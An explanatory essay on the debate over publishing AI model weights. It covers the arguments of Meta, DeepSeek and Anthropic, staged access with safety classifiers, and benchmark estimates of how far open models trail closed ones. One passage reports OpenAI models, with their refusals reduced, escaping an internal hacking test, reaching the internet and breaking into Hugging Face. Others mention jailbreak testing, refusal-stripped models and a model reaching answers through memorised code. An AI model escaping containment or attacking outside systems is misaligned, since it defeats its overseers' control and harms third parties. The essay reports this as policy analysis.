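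If the premise is false, and attackers would otherwise lack comparable models, publishing weights gives attackers those models too. The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a release puts the model beyond its developer's control and others can modify it in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. But their answer deals only with cyberattacks, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix the weakness first. They do not mention biological weapons, where having the same model as the attacker helps a defender much less.

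On biology, Mark Zuckerberg notes in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026) that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials rather than knowledge, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. For open-weight models, that change would come too late, a weakness NTIA admitted in its own approach in 2024.

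### Keeping power out of a few hands

The letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Zuckerberg turns this into a general theory of safety. His subject is superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold conflicting values, so no single AI system could act in everyone's interest.
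2. Whoever controlled the only superintelligence, even with good intentions, would have to put some people's values above others'.
3. Free societies handle such conflicts by letting competing interests check one another.
4. Safety therefore depends on many people having powerful AI, more than on perfecting one system.

Zuckerberg illustrates the last step with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. The example is persuasive partly because courts are designed to balance two sides. Where attacking is much easier than defending, giving both sides the same tools does not balance them. Zuckerberg replies that the police and the military will have more computing power than criminals, so they will get more out of the same models.

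That reply weakens the case for publishing weights in another way. If computing power decides who gets the most from a model, a person running downloaded weights on one graphics card will get far less than a company with data centres. Zuckerberg also worries that an AI able to improve itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and outweigh everyone else combined. Publishing weights would help against that only if the leading developer published its own.

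Most of the essay is also about spreading the use of AI rather than control over it. Meta plans to run personal agents for billions of people, free or at low prices, on terms that Meta sets and could change. Publishing the weights would give those people something Meta could not take back, but the essay commits the company only to releasing "some open source models soon". The argument about power supports open weights more strongly than Meta's plans do. Zuckerberg does accept a check on himself, and says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models.

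Both texts also appeal to American leadership. The signers warn that restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models and would rather make American ones the best, which he thinks requires looser rules on training data and distillation. But he also wants to keep export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories down. He wants power spread widely among individuals and America ahead of other nations, and he never explains how far that spread of power should extend to people in China.

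### What weights alone can do

Some of these arguments need only the weights. Others are much stronger if the developer also publishes its training data and code.

| Argument | What weights alone allow | What data and code add |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Running and adapting the model | Little for most users |
| Competition | Rival hosts and applications | Help for new developers training rival models |
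| Customers' control | Keeping a model and its improvements | The ability to rebuild it without its original developer |
| Outside scrutiny | Testing behaviour and studying the model's internal workings | Tracing a flaw or bias to its source, and checking how the developer trained the model |
| Defence | Analysing attacks privately, without a provider's filters | Checking for weaknesses that someone planted in the training data |
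| Spreading power | Continuing to use models that already exist | Knowing how to make the next one, given the computing power |

People who have only a model's weights depend on a company such as Meta or DeepSeek to publish the next model, and that company can stop releasing weights. Meta has already moved from its open Llama models to a closed flagship.

### Why DeepSeek publishes its models

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argues mostly that openness benefits DeepSeek. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that the advantage a company gains from secrecy is temporary, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He thought rivals could not easily copy DeepSeek's team or the knowledge it builds up. He said that publishing "does not cost us anything" and attracts engineers, who take pride in seeing others follow their work. He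 also wanted other companies to build products on DeepSeek's models while it concentrated on research. He said DeepSeek would not follow OpenAI and Mistral in turning to closed models.

A fuller explanation surfaced in July 2026, when a transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors in May circulated online. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that software transcribed the speech, AI tidied the text, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In the version that ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports, Liang calls openness a way of sharing the gains. He says that if AI came to make up a tenth of the economy, history would cast aside anyone who tried to keep that for themselves. He also says that DeepSeek will not publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself.

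In the transcript, Liang says price is part of what keeps competitors from hosting DeepSeek's models and taking its customers. DeepSeek charges just enough to earn back its hardware costs in ten months, which, according to Huxiu's summary, leaves outside hosts no profit. Customers still gain from open weights, because hosts could return if DeepSeek raised its price. Liang also thinks few rivals could copy the strategy, since small companies lack the resources for frontier research and large ones struggle to organise it.

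In 2024 Liang had said that publishing involved no loss, which seems to conflict with his later description of it as giving something up. The two claims are consistent if he thinks a model maker could not have kept those gains for long anyway. A passage translated by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, supports this reading. In it, Liang says that AI developers cannot take most of the industry's profit because only time and cost separate them.

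All this makes openness look like a sensible strategy for a company trying to catch up, but Liang does not discuss whether a particular release is safe. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, notes that the four-hour meeting never covered the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), which DeepSeek says it aims to build.

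### What the signers stand to gain

Many of the signers would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia is the clearest case, since every downloaded model runs on processors, and Nvidia makes most of them. When the company released a free model in August, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Free AI should be great for chips," according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*. Microsoft rents out computing power, Hugging Face hosts open models, and startups that build on AI want cheaper models.

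Meta still earns its money mainly from advertising, so it gains when free models weaken competitors who charge for theirs. But its interest is less simple than when it published Llama, because over the past year it turned to proprietary models that it could charge for, as Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark with closed weights. On the day Zuckerberg published his manifesto, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough for a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It said it intended to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark too.

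None of this shows the arguments are wrong. Whether competition among hosts lowers a model's price does not depend on what Nvidia earns, and anyone can check it against the hosts' price lists. Motives matter more when readers have to take a signer's word, and they may also help explain what the signers left out. The letter includes no level of capability at which a developer should stop publishing weights, and no test for finding one.

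Anthropic also has an interest, because it sells access to closed models, but that does not refute its arguments either. The Cato Institute sells no models and still opposes restrictions on open ones, though it starts from a general distrust of government regulation.

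## The case for keeping weights closed

The case for closed weights need not apply to every model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects to open weights for models that could do serious harm, but in his reply to the July letter he denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers, and users pay only for the computing needed to run them.

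### Amodei's two fears and three proposals

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat. Open weights have little to do with this fear, since the most dangerous model, he writes, may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

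He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. In this case he does think open weights can carry more risk than closed ones, whichever country they come from. But he argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce that risk, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledges that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

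He proposes three other measures:

- **Chips.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. This would limit the models China can train.
- **Distillation.** It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls and come within a few months of the American frontier.
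- **Testing.** Developers should have to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Only the testing proposal deals directly with the decision to publish weights. Amodei wants tests to show whether open models add risk, and he mentions research that might make them safer. But testing would have to be global, because without the Chinese government's agreement, the developers of the strongest open-weight models could ignore it. Amodei thinks agreement is possible because AI-made biological weapons would threaten China too.

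He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. This modest claim would not justify much caution if developers could undo a bad release.

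### Why a mistaken release is permanent

Developers keep learning about a model after release, but only those who keep the weights closed can act on what they learn later for every user. In July 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman delayed the company's new open-weight models for more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025). Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that the public risk is that outsiders "can possess" a model, not that they can see it.

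Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability that the tests missed, and that someone notices it a month after release. If the model is closed, attackers have had the ability for one month. If its weights are open, they keep it until defences catch up, which might take two years. The expected exposure is 0.02 months for the closed model and 0.48 months for the open one, or 24 times as long. A developer should therefore be much surer that a model is safe before publishing its weights than before selling access to it.

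However, the multiple shrinks if other developers are close behind. If a rival would publish an equally capable model after four months anyway, the first developer's release adds at most four months of exposure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) makes the related point that closed weights may gain time, but capable states will train or steal what they want. Supporters of closed weights can accept this, because their aim is to gain time.

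Anthropic's experience shows why it matters that a developer can step in after release. Before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before people use them at scale. This approach works only if the company can see the requests. Users of an open-weight model may not even need a jailbreak, because other people have already removed the refusals from many models and posted the altered copies on Hugging Face.

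### Why biology may favour attackers

The argument is strongest for biological weapons. A company can often fix a software flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine against a new virus has to be designed, tested, manufactured and delivered. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

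Mark Zuckerberg's answer to the same danger was to control physical materials instead of knowledge, and this is the main point on which the two men differ. If making a dangerous virus requires scarce materials or equipment, governments can control those and let the models circulate. But if common supplies are enough, access to the model is one of the few things anyone can still control.

Anthropic tested its models on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's strongest models did better than specialised protein models, although they had not been trained for this task. The result shows biological skill, but only on what Anthropic calls the simplest viral trait to predict. It does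 not show that a novice could make a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Amodei says that tests before release should settle such questions.

### How closed models pay for their successors

The competitive argument starts from the cost of training. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that substantially all its revenue comes from its AI tools, and it has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports. It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of sales at its pace in the first half of 2026. Sales appear to have covered most of its spending so far, since blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion.

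More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic published a new model's weights on the day of release, competing hosts would drive down the model's price during the months when Anthropic earns most from it. The argument for keeping older models closed is weaker, since they bring in less than a fifth of revenue, though a free older model could still tempt some customers away from the new one.

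Companies with other sources of income also keep the weights of their best models closed. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, describes Meta as having "one model to sell and one to give away". In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model since it turned away from Llama, and kept the weights closed. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

Publishing also gives rivals the result of expensive research for free. They can sell the model or use it without limit to generate training data for their own, though the weights alone are not enough for them to learn how to build the next one. A foreign army could also use the model. It follows from Amodei's main fear, though he does not say so in his post, that chip controls would achieve much less if American companies published the models they trained on the restricted chips, although China would still need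 enough chips to run those models at scale.

OpenAI has given both financial and safety reasons for keeping its models closed. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that OpenAI originally planned to release everything as a nonprofit, according to the website Frontier Voices. As each GPT model needed more computing, the team decided that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. OpenAI adopted a structure that allowed limited profits and gradually closed the weights of its best models. Altman described the open-weight models of August 2025 as the product of "billions of dollars of research", but Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, pointed out that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret. On the day of that release, OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) called open versus closed a "false choice" and said that the country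 needed both, but did not explain why the strongest models should be the closed ones.

### Staged access at Anthropic

Staged access means giving a model first to vetted users and widening access later. Anthropic tried this with its strongest models in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, citing a large increase in capabilities in the accompanying safety report. It gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on the programme, promises up to $100 million in usage credits and reports that the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers.

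The plan had four steps:

1. Defenders use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.
2. Meanwhile, the developer builds new safeguards and tries them out on a less dangerous model.
3. When the safeguards hold up well enough, the developer offers the model to everyone with those safeguards in place.
4. Vetted users get the same model with some of the safeguards lifted.

Anthropic reached the third step on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group. Both use the same underlying model. With Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation. When they find one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the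 cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It kept the same division for the next versions in September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

A head start matters because capable models leave defenders less time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Anyone slow to install a fix would be exposed almost at once. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies. When Anthropic announced the April restrictions, Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the trusted partners, found the security risks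 credible and the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

Staged access also has drawbacks for legitimate users. Anthropic admits that it set its classifiers to be cautious and that they catch harmless requests. At launch they sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model, so ordinary biologists could not use the new one for their work. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on these models, including business customers', for 30 days to look for attacks that develop over many requests. This retention rules the models out for some of the hospitals and banks that want open weights for privacy.

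The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another weakness. OpenAI was running an internal hacking test on its own models, with their refusals reduced, when they escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Closed weights did not prevent this, and OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. Closed models' filters also hindered Hugging Face's investigators, and Mishcon de Reya concludes that safeguards on a vendor's servers "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". That goes too far, since such safeguards also stop criminals who have only an ordinary account. The firm recommends tiered access with real accountability, which would extend staged access to more professionals.

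### Whether the safety argument is a business strategy

Critics say that companies like Anthropic warn about open weights because cheap open models threaten their sales. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of this, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei's proposals would help his company, because limits on chips and distillation would hold back the Chinese developers that undercut its prices, and a large company can absorb the cost of mandatory tests more easily than a small one.

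The charge of self-interest extends beyond Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, OpenAI is reportedly still lobbying against open weights despite signing the letter supporting them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke of King's College London finds it suspicious that the companies called for slower AI development just as Chinese models were undercutting them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". But both believe the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

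Amodei can reply that he opposes the ban that would have protected Anthropic most directly, and that his testing rule would cover Anthropic's models and exempt small developers. He can also point to his consistency, since he described both of his fears in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. But January 2026 was a year after DeepSeek's R1, so warnings from before 2025 are better evidence. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it cited safety when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, before it had a business selling access to models.

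Evidence can separate the two motives only where safety and profit point in different directions. Four kinds would help.

Anthropic seems to have lost sales because of its own restrictions. It kept Mythos Preview off the open market for about two months, and Mowshowitz lists its data-retention rule among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter. But the company was short of computing capacity in June, so it also had a commercial reason to begin with few customers. American export controls later took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks, and accounts of the cause differ. The Decoder says Amodei's warnings about his own models helped prompt the government's action, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* traces it to a dispute in which the White House reported a security flaw and Anthropic questioned how serious it was.

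A rule designed for safety would restrict any model with dangerous abilities and allow harmless ones, even if they took customers from Anthropic, while a rule designed to protect sales would restrict whatever models competed with Claude. The test will be whether Anthropic accepts the release of a strong open-weight rival that meets the safety rule.

Amodei calls harmless models a public good, so if danger were Anthropic's only concern, it could publish the weights of an old Claude model that tests had found harmless. A refusal would suggest that Anthropic also wants to protect commercial secrets. But publishing one would not prove good intentions. In a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from court records, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3, partly because it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new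 efforts to get funded".

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares, describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board and whose members have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the filing plays down how much the company would pay for safety. A decision by the trust to delay a profitable release against the founders' wishes would be much stronger evidence that it can overrule the business than the structure itself.

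## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Keeping a model's weights closed protects people from its dangerous abilities only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has them too, so a shorter lag gives defenders less time. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similarly strong hacking skills.

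Supporters of open weights want the lag to be short, because anyone who adapts a published model starts with one that is behind the best closed models. A lag of three months is easier to accept than one of a year and a half. Many jobs do not need the best model, as the argument from access holds, but new closed models also make new kinds of work possible. For this reason, the newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up", and its author still pays for the best closed model.

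The size of the gap also matters to people who want to slow AI development. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

### Computing a lag

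Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To find an open-weight model's lag, an analyst counts back to the first closed model that scored at least as high. These are some of the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, with the range of uncertainty around each:

| Model | Release | Weights | ECI score | Range |
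|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | Closed | 149.7 | 147.0–156.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Closed | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Closed | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Open | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had scored just below that, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed it 153 days earlier, so the lag was about five months. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, is the only model that might have passed 151.6 sooner, but it had no score in Epoch AI's table that month. If it would have scored above 151.6, the lag was closer to six and a half months.

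The ranges make the length of the lag much less certain. If Kimi K2.6's true score is at the bottom of its range, 148.4, then GPT-5 had already beaten it in August 2025 and the lag was more than eight months. If its true score is at the top, 159.3, it was ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro and there was no lag.

That overstates the problem a little, because the errors in different models' scores are related. An index that happens to include many easy tests will raise several models at once. Epoch AI therefore compares models in pairs:

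1. It draws a random sample of its benchmark results, in which some results appear twice and others not at all, and recalculates every model's score. It does this many times.
2. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it picks the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
3. It counts that model as having caught up with an earlier closed leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.
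4. It finds the last date on which the open model had caught up with the best closed model, and counts the time since then.

The gap averaged four months over those days. But the 5 percent rule is lenient toward open models, since one that loses 94 of 100 comparisons still counts as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the average gap rose to six months.

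The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. On average, the best open model was 8 points behind the best closed one. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months therefore seems a fairer summary of Epoch AI's data than the four months in its headline.

### One model, several answers

Other evaluators use different tests and get quite different results, even for the same model. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested it on hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics and put it about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026)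 found V4 Pro level with a Claude model only 2.2 months older on the Intelligence Index, a general score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

The two methods also give different lags for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. On the Intelligence Index, it scored level with GPT-5.4, then little more than three months old.

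The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models only on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short exercises, with five attempts at each, and on a set of simulated networks. An attack on one of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Relative to closed models, both open models did worse on the long attacks than on the short exercises.

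| Evaluator | Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | More than 7 months | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Several subjects combined | 8 months | 6 months |

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the ECI for hacking and reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models* records that Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months in September 2026 on a very different skill, understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

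In December, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind closed models. He used another general index from Artificial Analysis and measured the time since the release of the first closed model with an equal score. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot AI published the weights. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

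### Why the estimates differ

Part of the explanation is that good models now get nearly the same scores on some tests. In November 2025, CAISI tested another Moonshot AI model, Kimi K2 Thinking. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 89.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8. DeepSeek's original R1 scored 87.5, so the test had almost no room left to show progress. On a set of mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93.1 to 91.8. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0 against GPT-5's 73.5, and it also scored below Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old. An index made mostly of tests like MMLU-Pro will show a short lag regardless of how the models compare on other tasks.

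Developers also train for the tests they expect people to use. They can do this without cheating by building practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do it more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. If so, its own estimate of the lag is too low.

A 2026 analysis estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It divided each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight one reached each step. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

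This is the best evidence that public tests overstate how good open models are, but it has some weaknesses. Several of the private tests were not completely private. Evaluators also often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host with faulty software can make a model look worse than it is. That would make the lag look longer on private tests in particular.

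Closed models benefit from familiar questions too. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, and code memorised from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Familiarity therefore makes scores a poor guide to skill on new problems, but it makes open models' lag look shorter only if they benefit from it more than closed models do.

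The measured gap can change even within a single index. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Artificial Analysis then changed its tests, and in November Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Raschka avoided this index because its tests change between versions.

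Epoch AI also revises its scores. It scored the July 2025 version of Kimi K2 at 134.8 in October 2025 and at 140.6 in its May 2026 table. GPT-5 stood at 150 in both tables, so the revision narrowed the gap between the two models by more than a third.

Evaluators also have to limit how many tokens a model may use. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study by Lyptus that measured the length of hacking task a model completes half the time, based on how long human experts need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens. A tight limit can therefore hide much of what a strong model can do, and it makes the measured lag shorter if closed models make better use of extra tokens.

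That did not happen on AISI's short tasks. The institute repeated the comparison with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, and matched the open models to the same closed ones. On "The Last Ones", with 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI says it cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

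Finally, these methods ignore models that nobody outside the developer can use. Epoch AI gives this as a second reason why its figure may be too low. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would add months to the lag.

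Adding all of that time would overstate the gap, though, because open-weight developers also wait before releasing weights. Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and released the weights 12 days later. Unreleased models matter when measuring how far American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones, but customers choosing between products can ignore them, as can most defenders, since criminals cannot use unreleased models either.

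### Whether the lag has narrowed since R1

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that open models are catching up. They divide the history of language models into periods, measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each, and conclude that this time halves with each period. In the period of reasoning models, it took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025. In the current period of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months.

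This is weak evidence of a trend. There have been only three periods, and a drop from eight and a half months to six is not a halving. The method also measures how long it takes to catch up with one early model, while the companies that made it move on to newer models. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on the analysts' own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

The Intelligence Index seems to show an even larger change. By yaroslavvb's calculation, the lag was 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, a month before R1, and has since been about two to three and a half months. The 9.8-month figure is doubtful because it treats V3 as the equal of Claude 3 Opus, while Epoch AI's October 2025 table puts V3 well ahead, at 132.3 to 126.8. On Epoch AI's scores, the first closed model to pass V3's level was o1-preview, released only three and a half months before V3. yaroslavvb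 also warns that the index is unreliable for older models, because it scores them on today's difficult tests.

Raschka's figures also fall, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July 2024, so R1's lag was not typical of earlier models.

AISI provides the best evidence that the gap is narrowing. It put the gap at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. It has not published the earlier results in detail. Both figures cover only hacking, and AISI warns that they do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 came after those jumps, but it uses different tests, so it cannot show that the gap widened again.

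Other evidence points to a longer lag. Epoch AI's average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, though the difference is small and the periods differ greatly in length. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since, on both public and private tests. This fits the earlier point that R1 appeared when a little extra computing still brought large gains in reasoning.

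The estimates do not show that the lag has clearly narrowed since January 2025. It has probably stayed at about three to six months on general indices and has been longer, perhaps six to ten months, on private tests and long tasks. The longer lag matters more to a business that wants to hand whole projects to a model. AISI's figures suggest that the lag in hacking, the skill that worries governments most, falls between the two ranges.

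Mozilla estimated the lag at three to six months in September 2026. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as the United States closes loopholes in chip rentals and American companies make distillation harder. This forecast depends on how much Chinese developers rely on rented chips and distillation.

Better measurement would settle much of the disagreement. One evaluator would need to keep a large set of tasks secret and unchanged for several years, include some that take a skilled person days, and give every model the same tools and token limit. It would run open models from the downloaded weights on its own computers, so that no outside host could leak the questions or distort the results. CAISI and AISI are well placed to do this, since they already test open and closed models side by side.

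The next few releases will provide a rough check on the length of the lag. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and on 3 December it led Raschka's index with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open-weight model should reach 368 by about February 2027 if the lag is three months, but not until July if it is eight.

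## Whether openness speeds research

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind closed ones since R1, but a steady lag does not show whether openness speeds research. Closed companies also read published papers, so if openness helped everyone equally, the whole field would move faster and the lag would stay the same. Publishing methods might also affect research differently from publishing weights. R1 is a useful case because DeepSeek published both.

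### Rebuilding R1 from DeepSeek's paper

DeepSeek explained how it trained R1 but did not release the training data or the exact settings. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, surveyed the many teams that tried to reconstruct the missing data and settings.

In one tiny attempt, *TinyZero*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model with 3 billion weights on number puzzles, including Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For under $30, the model learned to check its work and search for solutions. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* exaggerated this result. The team reproduced R1-Zero's learning method on simple puzzles, not R1 itself, and the $30 did not include the cost of training the starting model, which Alibaba had already published.

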